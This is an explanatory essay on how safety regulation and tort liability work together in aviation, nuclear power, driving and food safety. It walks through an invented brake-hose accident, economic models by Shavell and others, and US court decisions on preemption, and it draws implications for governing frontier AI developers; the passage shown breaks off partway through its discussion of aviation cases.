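# How Regulation and Tort Liability Work Together in Aviation, Nuclear Power, Driving and Food Safety, and What This Suggests for Frontier AI

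## How safety regulation and tort liability work, and where they meet

Safety regulation and tort liability both govern most dangerous industries. Safety regulation consists of rules that a public authority sets and enforces whether or not anyone has been harmed. Tort liability requires those who wrongfully harm others to pay them damages, and victims enforce it by suing. In the United States, federal agencies supervise airlines, reactor operators, carmakers and meat packers before an accident, and injured people can sue these companies afterwards.

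Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether safety regulation and tort liability do more together than either does alone. The argument now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) support using both for these companies, though they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They point out that using both is standard in civil aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production. That alone is weak evidence that the combination works, since courts were awarding damages long before modern safety agencies existed, and the two systems may coexist simply because nobody has changed the arrangement.

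### A brake hose and its regulator

The following invented accident shows how the real rules apply. A supplier makes 40,000 brake hoses, the flexible tubes that carry fluid to the brakes, on a machine that crimps the metal end fittings too loosely. A carmaker installs them, one per car. Two years later, a hose bursts as a driver brakes for a queue of traffic. Half of her brakes still work, but the car doesn't stop in time and hits a truck, and the crash breaks her pelvis.

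Regulation began long before the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for vehicles and their parts under a federal act of 1966. *Standard No. 106; Brake hoses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets labelling and performance requirements for hoses, with the stated purpose of reducing deaths and injuries from hoses that rupture. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* covers the braking system as a whole and turns "safe brakes" into requirements that an engineer can check. In its basic test, a car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres in at least one of six attempts. The test sequence also includes stops with one hydraulic circuit out of action, and a light must warn the driver of a gross loss of brake fluid.

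However, NHTSA does not approve or test products such as the hose before they go on sale. The manufacturer certifies its own work, and under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) it may not do so if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false. The letters DOT on an air brake hose are the manufacturer's certification, not government approval. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency buys vehicles and parts from dealers and retailers and tests them. Suppose it never buys one of the loose hoses.

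The driver can then file a complaint, though a single complaint may not prompt action for a while. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for car owners, staff weigh the number and severity of complaints against the number of vehicles on the road and look for a trend. If they see one, they ask the manufacturer for its records of crashes, injuries and warranty claims. The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and a fuller engineering analysis within 18. A manufacturer that disagrees with the result can challenge a recall order in federal court. The agency bears the burden of proof there, and the manufacturer need not repair anything while the case is pending.

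Manufacturers start most recalls before NHTSA is involved, and the law requires them to report a safety defect once they find it. NHTSA administered nearly 900 recalls in 2020, covering more than 55 million vehicles and other items. These totals don't show how much of manufacturers' readiness to recall comes from fear of the agency and how much from fear of lawsuits. In a recall, the company writes to the owners and repairs the car free of charge, replaces it, or refunds the price less depreciation. The free remedy covers cars up to 15 years old.

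The government can also fine a company that sells parts below the standard or fails in its recall duties. The fine is up to $27,874 per violation, and every vehicle or part counts as a separate violation. For a related series of violations the maximum is $139,356,994, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* as it stood in August 2026. About 5,000 bad hoses would reach that maximum, so the largest possible fine works out at roughly $3,500 per hose for 40,000 hoses and about $350 per hose for 400,000. The driver receives none of this money, but the regulatory system does get her a car with a sound brake hose or a refund of the car's price.

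### The driver's lawsuit

To recover her hospital bills and lost wages, she has to sue, usually under state law. Judges made most of American tort law case by case, and each of the 50 states has its own version.

Her lawyer can start with negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A company owes this care to everyone its activity foreseeably puts at risk, so she can sue the hose supplier even though she never bought anything from it. She must prove that the supplier failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. The federal standard helps her prove the first point. Under the rule known as negligence per se, breaking a safety law meant to prevent the harm in question counts as negligence, and Standard No. 106 is meant to prevent ruptured hoses. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat such a violation as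 powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Courts also give weight to industry customs that did not come from regulators.

The alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. It also plays a part in product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products. Lawyers sort such defects into three kinds:

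- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. The loose crimp is one. Here liability is typically strict, and a spotless factory is no defence.
- A design defect affects every unit, because the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, usually when a safer and practical alternative existed. An example would be a sound hose that the carmaker's engineers routed against a hot exhaust pipe.
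- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk or how to avoid it. If the hose needs replacing after six years and the owner's manual has nothing on the subject, that may be one.

For claims about defective design or inadequate warnings, many courts apply a test close to negligence, though the test varies by state. Product liability is therefore a mixture of standards, although people often call all of it "strict".

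The claim is followed by discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The driver's lawyer can ask for the crimp tests, the machine's maintenance log, the emails about both, and earlier complaints. If an engineer reported the loose fittings in the spring and a manager shipped the hoses anyway, this is most likely to come out in discovery, and the case would then be worth much more.

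The two sides will probably settle at that point. The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and a case that goes to judgment can take several years or even decades. If this one reaches a jury and she wins, she receives compensatory damages for her treatment, lost wages and pain. If the company acted recklessly or maliciously, the jury may add punitive damages to punish it and deter others.

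The supplier may not pay much of this itself. With liability insurance, an insurer covers damages and legal costs up to a limit in return for a premium. This makes the driver more likely to be paid. It also creates moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the cost of harm, unless the insurer inspects its customers or charges the careless ones more. Insurers sometimes act as private regulators in this way, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that some writers think insurers' influence on safety is overstated.

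### Where the two systems touch

Like negligence per se, the vehicle safety statute links regulation and tort liability. Under the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws*, recall remedies are in addition to a victim's other legal rights, so a free repair does not end her claim.

A harder case is a hose that passed every federal test and burst anyway. Under the same section, complying with a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability at common law, the judge-made law that includes most tort law. Yet the section also requires any state standard for the same aspect of performance to be identical to the federal one. On a plain reading, a jury may award damages because the hose was not stronger, even though the state's legislature may not require a stronger one. Under the statutes governing some other industries, Congress or the courts have gone as far as preemption, in which federal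 law displaces state law, including state tort claims.

The cast also changes from one industry to the next.

| Industry | Main US safety regulator | Who is usually sued |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Federal Aviation Administration | Airlines, aircraft owners and operators, makers of aircraft and parts |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The plant operator |
| Driving | NHTSA for vehicles; the states for drivers and traffic rules | Other drivers, and less often makers of vehicles and parts |
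| Food | Food and Drug Administration for most foods; Department of Agriculture for meat and poultry | Processors, restaurants, retailers and growers |

A new airliner design needs a certificate and a reactor needs a licence before it can operate, whereas carmakers certify their own cars and most foods go on sale without prior approval. Lawsuits therefore play a larger role in some industries than in others. In driving, the usual defendant is a private person with car insurance, so driving cases are a poor guide to how liability works for a corporation with a safety department.

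### Five claimed advantages of tort

Supporters of tort say it does five things that regulation does not: it compensates victims, imposes a duty that covers risks regulators did not foresee, forces defendants to disclose information through discovery, allows enforcement that does not depend on one agency, and makes defendants pay more when they cause more harm. These are claims about how tort works in practice, and any of them could be false in a given industry.

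Compensation looks like the safest of them after the hose case, but it depends on victims suing. The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman, in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, cites research in which only one in 10 medical malpractice injuries led to a lawsuit. She adds that where many people suffer similar losses, a public scheme modeled on workers' compensation could pay them without a tort suit. The figures to look for are the share of victims who receive anything and the share of the money that reaches them.

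Regulations go out of date and can miss risks that no rule foresaw. Standard No. 135, for example, requires a foot control for the brakes, which a car with no driver does not need. The Brake Report, a trade publication, describes an NHTSA proposal to drop the requirement for vehicles that run only on automated driving systems. The duty of reasonable care needs no such amendment, because a court applies it to the facts after the harm. But courts usually refuse damages for injuries that the defendant could not have foreseen, so tort liability covers a risk that the regulator missed only if a careful company would have spotted it.

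At least for cars, regulators can demand internal data, as plaintiffs can through discovery. A manufacturer that refuses NHTSA's demand faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day. But a plaintiff's lawyer also has a strong personal interest in finding a damaging email. Executives know this, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability may keep companies from investigating their risks or writing them down. The threat of discovery would then leave everyone with less information.

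An agency can run short of staff or adopt the industry's point of view. Victims bring lawsuits in many courts across many states, and van der Merwe and colleagues think this system is harder for industry to capture than one central office, although they concede that industry has long lobbied legislatures for "tort reform". Private lawsuits also fail to address some harms. If smoke from a hundred chimneys makes a town ill, nobody can prove which chimney made a particular resident sick, and if each resident loses only a little, nobody has much reason to sue. Rose-Ackerman would leave both situations to regulation.

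Damages rise with the harm, whereas the fine for the hoses stops growing at about 5,000 units. If 60 drivers suffer losses of $1 million each, the supplier owes $60 million, and if 600 do, it owes $600 million. But a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause is judgment-proof, and the threat of damages beyond what it can pay gives it no further financial reason to be careful. This matters most for rare catastrophes, where Rose-Ackerman's criteria can conflict. She prefers tort for very unlikely events, since writing and enforcing rules for all of them is expensive, but she prefers regulation where the injurer could not pay for the harm.

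### What "complementary" has to mean

Suppose that all five claims hold. Tort could still be a bad addition to regulation, because precautions cost money as well and a company can take too many of them. The sum to watch is the expected cost of harm plus the cost of the precautions against it, which is also what the economist Steven Shavell's well-known model of the two tools seeks to minimise. Write *T* for that total. Regulation and tort are complementary if

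*T*(both) < *T*(regulation alone) and *T*(both) < *T*(tort alone).

In words, adding either tool lowers the total, given that the other is already there.

Some made-up numbers show what this rules out. Let the total be 100 with neither tool, 70 with tort alone and 50 with regulation alone. If it is 42 with both, they are complementary. If it is 55 with both, they are not: tort was well worth having while there was no regulation, and became a burden once regulation arrived. (Economists often use "complements" more strictly, for tools that each make the other more valuable. In the case of 42, tort saves 30 on its own and only 8 on top of regulation, so by that usage the two are substitutes. Both are still worth having.)

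Tort is justified as a stopgap if *T*(tort alone) < *T*(neither), which is a much easier test to pass. Rose-Ackerman's example is *Larsen v. General Motors*, a 1968 case in which a federal appeals court held that the common-law standard of reasonableness could serve "until the legislature imposes higher standards". Van der Merwe and colleagues make a stopgap argument when they observe that the United States had little if any regulation of frontier AI in 2024. They also argue that tort should stay once regulation exists. That claim needs separate evidence, because tort's success in an unregulated field doesn't show that it is worth keeping alongside regulation. Strictly, a fall in accidents after legislators add one tool to the other doesn't show that the addition was worthwhile either, unless someone has also counted what the extra precautions cost.

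Rose-Ackerman explains how the total could go up. If an agency has already balanced benefits against costs in setting its standard, a jury that demands more pushes companies into precautions that cost more than they save. If the agency instead charges companies a fee equal to the harm they cause, damages on top make them pay twice. In her account, tort helps where the agency's enforcement has gaps or its fines bear little relation to the damage, as with the capped fine for the hoses. For ordinary standards of this kind, she would therefore have negligence law define due care as meeting the agency's standard, so that lawsuits punish only violations. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of that arrangement because a company that is protected from lawsuits once it complies has less reason to exceed the standard. Which concern matters more depends on how good the standard is. Excessive precaution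 is the more serious worry where regulators know the technology well and keep their rules current, while a duty that goes beyond the rules has more to add where they are crude or out of date.

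## Economic models of using regulation and liability together

Economists have worked out conditions under which adding tort to regulation should lower *T*, the expected cost of harm plus the cost of precautions. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two tools on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) contains the formal version of the argument and most of the examples.

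People often know more about the risks they create than an agency does, which favours liability over regulation. A man who fells a tree in his back garden knows far more about that tree and the neighbour's garage than an agency could, and if he has to pay for any damage to the garage, he has a reason to use what he knows. An agency can do as well or better where the facts are common knowledge (speeding past a school is dangerous), easy to find out (how to pasteurise milk), or so technical that it takes epidemiologists to assess them.

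Regulation has an advantage over liability when companies can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets runs a plant that could explode and do $100 million of harm. A safety system costing $50,000 a year would lower the yearly chance of an explosion by one in 1,000. It would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year, more than it costs. But it would save the company only $10,000 a year, because the company can't lose more than it owns, so a company that cares only about its own costs won't buy it. This is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell mentions hotel fires, dam collapses and explosions as harms that can exceed the assets of whoever caused them, and he thinks the problem can affect large firms too.

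A low chance of being sued has much the same effect. Victims are less likely to sue when the harm is untraceable and thinly spread, as with the chimney smoke. Shavell adds that suits are also less likely when an illness appears only long after the exposure.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone has been hurt, whereas inspectors have to visit careful and careless firms alike. In the extreme case where proper care prevents every accident, liability would cost nothing to run. Neither *T* nor Shavell's formal model includes administrative costs.

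### The model

A firm spends *x* dollars on care. The probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does *h* dollars of harm. Society wants each firm to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*.

At the best level of care, *x*\*(*h*), the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. This level is higher for more dangerous firms.

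If every victim sued and every firm could pay, liability alone would achieve this. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains why. Under strict liability, a firm pays for both care and harm, so minimising its own costs also minimises society's. Under negligence, if the court requires firms to spend exactly *x*\* on care, a firm that spends less must also pay for the harm and a firm that spends more gains nothing, so firms spend *x*\*. Negligence is harder for the court to apply because it must work out the right level of care for each firm, while under strict liability it only has to measure the harm.

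The 1983 model departs from this ideal in two ways. Victims sue with probability *q*, and a firm has assets *y*, beyond which it can't pay. Under strict liability the firm therefore minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, it takes too little care. It still takes more care the more harm it could do, but only up to the point where the harm equals its assets.

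The regulator has a different weakness. Each firm knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the industry, so it has to set one standard for all firms. The best standard it can set is the level of care that suits a firm of average danger. Safe firms then spend too much on care, and dangerous firms spend too little.

When regulation and liability are used together, a firm must meet the standard and is also liable for any harm, so it spends what the standard requires or what the threat of damages makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability. When the standard is the only tool, lowering it reduces care at every firm, including the most dangerous. When firms are also liable, the threat of damages already makes the dangerous ones spend more than the standard requires, so lowering it affects only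 the safer firms, which the higher standard had forced to spend too much. The new standard should suit the average firm among those that the threat of damages doesn't push above it.

Joint use is best only between two extremes. At one extreme, *q* or *y* is so low that even the most dangerous firm would spend less on safety under liability alone than the standard requires. Liability then adds nothing to safety, and the regulator should keep the standard it would have chosen without lawsuits. At the other extreme, every victim sues and every firm can pay in full, so regulation adds nothing.

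### Shavell's example in numbers

Let *p*(*x*) = *e*^(−0.1*x*), and let *h* be equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. Then *x*\*(*h*) = 10 ln(0.1*h*). A firm that would cause $10,000 of harm should spend $69.08 on care, and one that would cause $100,000 should spend $92.10. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard is $86.12, which is the right amount for a firm that would cause the average harm of $55,000.

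Under liability alone, a firm with enough assets to pay damages spends $1.05 too little on precautions if its chance of being sued is 90%, and $6.93 too little if the chance is 50%. The $6.93 shortfall makes accidents twice as likely as they should be.

Shavell compares three combinations of a firm's assets and its chance of being sued. The standards in the last column of the table are his. The other columns show average spending on care plus expected harm per firm, calculated from his formula. This total would be $94.62 if every firm spent the right amount on care.

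| Assets; chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000; 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000; 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000; 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

When firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone comes within 11 cents of the ideal. Adding a $70 standard affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and saves about a tenth of a cent per firm. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, the $76 standard affects firms that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm, and using both tools works better than using either alone. Shavell writes that liability alone also does better than the standard alone in this case, but by his formula the standard does better by 5 cents. With $60,000 in assets and a 50%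 chance of suit, the threat of damages would lead no firm to spend more than about $80 on safety. The best standard is therefore still $86.12, every firm spends exactly that, and lawsuits affect only who bears the loss.

The savings are tiny because the formula makes accidents very cheap to prevent. A firm that spent nothing on care would be certain to have an accident, but spending $86 prevents nearly all of them. The example is therefore useful for the direction of the effects but not for their size. Administrative cost could also easily change the answer. Shavell supposes that the liability system costs $200 to run per accident. At his average of three accidents per 10,000 firms, that is 6 cents per firm (his footnote prints 18 cents), while adding liability to the standard saves only 8 cents in the middle row.

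### When the regulator knows something that firms don't

The model so far assumes that firms know their own risks perfectly. In an extension, the harm has two parts. Each firm knows one part, which depends on its own circumstances, and only the regulator knows the other, which is the same for all firms. For instance, a factory owner might know how many people live downwind, while the agency's toxicologists know how poisonous the solvent is.

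In the numerical version, the firm's part ranges from $0 to $90,000, and the regulator's part is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Firms have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued. They don't know the regulator's part, so they act on the probabilities of its possible values, which average $10,000.

If the true figure is $10,000, the best standard alongside liability is $70, as before. If it is $20,000, firms underestimate the danger and the standard should rise to $81. If it is $0, firms already take more care than the risk justifies, and the regulator should set no standard. Without liability, the best standards would be $86.12, $87.80 and $84.12, respectively. The regulator's private knowledge therefore affects the best standard much more when firms can also be sued, because the standard then has to correct their misjudgment of the danger.

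This argument holds only if the agency doesn't simply tell firms what it knows. Shavell's explanation is that the information may be too complex or technical to pass on, which is plausible for a small workshop but less so for a company with its own toxicologists. If the agency can publish what it knows and firms believe it, liability gives them a reason to act on it, and this argument no longer supports a higher standard.

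Similar reasoning applies when the government charges a fee for risk instead of setting a standard. Rose-Ackerman worried that a company might pay twice for the same harm, once in fees and once in damages. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) concludes that liability should apply in full and that a tax should cover only the harms for which nobody sues. His reason is that a tax requires the state to estimate the harm in advance, whereas under liability the firm pays for the harm that actually occurs.

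### Firms that can't predict what a court will demand

In Shavell's model, informed firms never take too much care under liability, because they never expect to pay more than the harm they cause. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a 1987 working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen that the *American Economic Review* published in 1990, makes a case for using regulation and liability together even when firms are always sued for the harm they cause and can pay in full. In its model, the firm is subject to a negligence rule but doesn't know how much care the court will require.

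Let *A*(*x*) be the expected harm when the firm spends *x* on care, and let *R*(*x*) be the probability that the court's standard turns out to be higher than *x*. The firm pays damages only in that event, so it minimises

*x* + *A*(*x*) · *R*(*x*).

A firm that is unsure how much care a court will require has one reason to spend too little on safety and another to spend too much. It may escape liability even with too little care, so it counts only part of the harm that an extra dollar would prevent. But an extra dollar also improves its chance of meeting the court's standard, in which case it owes nothing. If the firm has only a vague idea of the standard, an extra dollar barely changes that chance, and the firm spends too little. If it has a good but imperfect idea, an extra dollar changes the chance a lot, and the firm spends too much to give itself a safety margin.

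Shavell's average firm would cause $55,000 of harm and should spend $86.12. If it thinks the court's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere within $5 of that figure, it spends about $88.50. If the range is $20 either way, it spends about $83.90. At $10 either way, the two effects cancel out and it spends about the right amount.

Now suppose a regulator sets a minimum standard, which the firm knows and must obey. Kolstad and colleagues assume the firm also infers that no court will require less care than the regulator does. With the most lenient verdicts ruled out, the firm is more likely to lose in court at any given level of care, so it spends more. For the firm with the $20 range, a minimum of $76.12 is just enough to raise its spending to the ideal $86.12. The regulator should therefore set the minimum below the level of care it wants, as in Shavell's model, though for a different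 reason. The firm with the $5 range was already too careful, so a standard that changes its expectations only increases the waste.

On this account, using regulation and liability together suits hazards for which nobody yet knows what reasonable care is. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example in 1987 and contrasted it with car accidents, where courts have decided many similar cases. Taken literally, the model implies that minimum standards for familiar hazards such as driving make matters worse. But it leaves out firms that can't pay damages, precautions by victims, administrative costs and mistakes by the regulator, all of which the three economists list as future work.

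The model's weak point is its assumption about what firms learn from the standard. A firm might just as well take a low federal minimum as a sign that courts will require little care, and the standard could then reduce the firm's care. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results on using regulation and liability together depend on how the standard changes the firm's expectations.

The algebra also has a gap. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a short comment on the published article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) point out that the firm should count the damages it expects in the cases it loses, which may differ from the average over all cases. For example, if courts demand more care when the harm has been worse, the cases it loses will tend to involve higher damages. The original results hold if the court awards damages equal to the harm expected beforehand,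 and if the probability of an accident doesn't depend on whatever makes the court's view uncertain. Ewerhart and Schmitz call these extra premises mild, but the first is less mild for real lawsuits because courts generally try to compensate the actual loss.

D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, consider cases where potential victims can affect their own exposure to a danger, and where damages would only partly compensate them because the harm is death or serious injury. In these cases, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with a safety standard.

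### Court errors that keep useful firms out

In the models discussed so far, a standard helps by making some firms more careful. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013), regulators instead protect safe firms from mistaken verdicts.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer make two main assumptions. The first is that courts sometimes blame firms that did nothing wrong. The second is that the firm's activity is worth more to society than to the firm itself, and that the government can't make up the difference with a subsidy. For example, a drug company may earn less from a new drug than the drug is worth to patients. They think the second assumption holds for almost any employer when jobs are scarce. They reckon that raising a dollar in tax costs the economy about 25 cents, so a firm that hires someone who had been receiving $20,000 in benefits creates a gain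 of $5,000 that it doesn't keep.

Firms in this model are either safe or unsafe. Unsafe firms should buy a certain precaution that would do nothing for safe firms. After an accident, the court can tell whether the firm bought the precaution but may be wrong about whether the firm needed it.

Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show the difficulty. A precaution costs 8. Without it, an unsafe power plant has a 10% chance of an accident, and the court recognises an unsafe plant 80% of the time. Damages must therefore be at least 8 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 100 to make the precaution worth buying. A safe plant has a 5% chance of an accident, and the court mistakes it for an unsafe one 30% of the time. Without the precaution, its owner expects to pay 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5 in damages. If he would gain only 1 from the plant, he won't build it. But the plant would be worth 15 to society and cause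 expected harm of 10 (a 5% chance of 200), so society loses a net benefit of 5.

The problem goes away if courts make no mistakes. It also goes away if the owner receives the full value of the plant. In that case, strict liability with damages equal to the harm gives the ideal result, and no regulator is needed.

Otherwise a regulator can help by judging the design before the owner builds. Suppose that courts award only 60 against a plant whose design the regulator has classified as safe. The owner's expected damages fall to 0.9, and he builds. The remaining damages are still useful because the regulator also makes mistakes. The owner of an unsafe plant approved by mistake would expect to pay 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 in damages. That is too little to make him pay 8 for the precaution, but it deters any owner who would gain less than 4.8 by building. Society is better off without such plants,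 since each would cause 20 in expected harm and is worth only 15.

If the plant were worth more than 20 to society, even a careless one would be better than none, and damages for approved plants should fall to zero. The model's condition for a full compliance defence or preemption is therefore hard to meet, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that "preemption should be quite rare". They think some vaccines and treatments for terminally ill patients might qualify, but aircraft maintenance doesn't, because it's hard to argue that badly maintained airliners do more good than harm.

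The regulator also has to be good at telling safe designs from unsafe ones. If it errs as often as the court, replacing courts with regulators brings no gain. The regulator must also examine each design, a requirement that fits reactors and new types of airliner much better than self-certified parts such as brake hoses.

Economists had earlier worried that negligence liability would lead to too much activity, rather than too little. Shavell explains that a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when deciding how much to produce. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find too little activity because they add benefits that the firm doesn't receive and mistaken verdicts against safe firms. They also assume that every accident leads to a lawsuit and that the firm can always pay. Where victims seldom sue, safe firms face less risk of mistaken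 verdicts, and the case for shielding them is weaker.

### From a model to an industry

Models like these prove that using both tools lowers *T* under certain assumptions, such as that firms know their own risks and that victims sue 65% of the time. They also show that a safety standard well below ideal care may be set at the right level when lawsuits back it up, so a low standard isn't enough to conclude that the regulator is lax. It isn't evidence that the regulator chose well either, since an industry that had captured its regulator would also want a low standard.

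Shavell also suggests, tentatively, that actual law resembles his model. Tort mostly handles ordinary accidents, such as falling trees and collisions on the pavement, while regulation concentrates on hazards that could bankrupt the injurer or that victims can't trace. Many risky activities come under both, and people regard the regulatory requirements as minimums. He adds that the resemblance is very approximate and that interest groups also influence the law. The resemblance would be better evidence for the model if someone had first measured assets, chances of suit and knowledge of risk in each field. Shavell judges them from examples, and a reader who already knows which activities the government regulates can easily find examples that fit.

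Some of these quantities are measurable. Claims records can show how often victims sue, and researchers have estimated this for food poisoning. A company's accounts and insurance policies show roughly how much it could pay in damages, though it can reduce that amount by putting its most dangerous business into a subsidiary with few assets. Others are much harder to observe, such as the range of verdicts that a firm's lawyers expect or the share of a product's value that its maker fails to capture. For frontier AI, even the possible size of the harm is disputed.

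The best mix of regulation and liability can depend heavily on which assumptions fit the case. Shavell counts nuclear accidents among the harms that could far exceed what a company can pay. In his model, the threat of lawsuits is then too weak, and safety has to depend mostly on regulation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer use a nuclear plant as an example where the threat is too strong and regulators should reduce liability for safe designs. Both could be right about different accidents at the same plant, since its owner might expect to pay in full for a small radiation leak but only a fraction of the cost of a catastrophe.

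## Statutes and court decisions on firms that followed the rules

In Shavell's model, a regulator should often set its standard below ideal care when firms also face lawsuits. That advice assumes that a firm can meet the standard and still lose in court. In American courts, firms that comply usually still risk liability, but the risk varies between industries, and even between claims about the same product.

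### Breaking a rule and obeying one

Breaking a safety rule hurts a firm in court more than obeying one helps it. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a victim can use the breach itself to prove negligence, but only if the rule was meant to protect people like her from the kind of harm she suffered. In the classic case, *Gorris v. Scott* (England, 1874), a shipowner ignored an order to carry livestock in pens, and the sea washed a customer's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the order was meant to prevent the spread of disease, so the customer couldn't rely on the breach.

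Where the rule does fit the harm, states differ on how much a breach proves. In some, a breach establishes negligence unless the firm has a recognised excuse, such as an emergency. In others, it creates a presumption of negligence that the firm may rebut. In still others, the jury weighs the breach along with the other evidence.

Following a safety regulation is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarised the case law on product liability in a 1998 Restatement. Under section 4, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses, but a product that complies may still be defective. A comment on the section makes an exception, allowing a court to treat compliance as conclusive proof that the product is not defective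 if the standard is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case, and came from a thorough, expert process.

The treatment differs because most safety rules are minimums for a whole industry. Rose-Ackerman points out that tort law then allows for special cases, because a victim can argue that a particular product needed a higher standard. She thinks a manufacturer should also be able to argue for a lower standard if customers use its product in an unusual way, but negligence per se rarely allows this.

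Some state legislatures have given firms a compliance defence, under which a firm that met the regulatory standard cannot be held liable, or is presumed not to be. Since 2003, Texas has presumed that a manufacturer is not liable if it met a mandatory federal standard for the risk in question. The victim can rebut this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information the agency needed to judge the standard.

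Preemption can have the same effect, but it is a question of federal law (Barney 2005, quoting the Restatement). Congress can preempt state law expressly, in a clause that specifies which state requirements it overrides. Judges can also infer preemption, either because federal law occupies a whole field or because a state duty would conflict with a federal one. Congress often adds a savings clause, which preserves some or all state claims. The vehicle safety statute has both an express preemption clause and a savings clause.

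### Driving: airbags and seat belts

The savings clause preserves common-law liability for carmakers that meet federal standards, but Honda still won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc.* (2000). Alexis Geier was hurt when her 1987 Honda hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she claimed that Honda was negligent in not installing one.

The federal standard in force when Honda built the car required carmakers to phase in passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, but let them choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other designs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the savings clause kept Geier's claim outside the express preemption clause but did not protect it from implied preemption. Sotomayor (2011), in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.*, quotes the Court's statement that the savings clause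 "does not bar the ordinary working of conflict pre-emption principles".

A tort duty to install airbags in every car would have conflicted with the regulator's reasons for allowing a choice of devices. The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) found that the Department of Transportation had deliberately rejected an all-airbag standard. The public had real or imagined worries about airbag safety, and officials feared a backlash like the one in the 1970s against interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until people in the front had buckled up. The department also expected a mix of devices to produce data on which worked best, give carmakers time to bring down the cost of airbags, and encourage cheaper alternatives.

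Eleven years later, the Court reached the opposite result on seat belts. Thanh Williamson was sitting in a rear aisle seat of her family's Mazda minivan when another vehicle struck it. She was wearing only a lap belt and died, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011). A 1989 version of the same federal standard let carmakers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat. The California courts dismissed the family's claim because of *Geier*.

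In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part found that the claim could proceed. The regulator had again given manufacturers a choice, but this time the choice served no larger plan. The department thought shoulder belts in aisle seats would be beneficial but did not require them, mainly because they would cost too much for the benefit. Justice Breyer, who also wrote the *Geier* opinion, reasoned that almost every federal standard reflects some judgment about cost. If such a judgment were enough for preemption, all federal minimums would become maximums and the savings clause would have little effect. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, concluded that *Williamson* limits *Geier* to cases where the agency's records show a significant commitment to manufacturers' choice.

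The distinction between the two cases is easier to defend as law than as economics. Rose-Ackerman's main worry was that juries would demand more than an agency that had already weighed benefits against costs. *Williamson* was such a case, but the Court let the suit go ahead. Cost estimates do go out of date, however, and in 2004 NHTSA adopted a rule requiring shoulder belts in the rear centre seats of new cars.

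The federal government's position probably also mattered. Its lawyers supported Honda in *Geier* and the Williamson family in *Williamson*, and both times the Court agreed with them about what the regulator had intended.

### Aviation: pilots and designs

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the operation and the design of aircraft differently in two decisions. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), passengers injured by turbulence on a flight from New York to San Juan claimed that the crew should have avoided it or warned them. The court held that federal law occupies the whole field of aviation safety and so sets the standard of care. State or territorial law still provides the remedy, so an injured passenger can recover damages for a breach of the federal standard.

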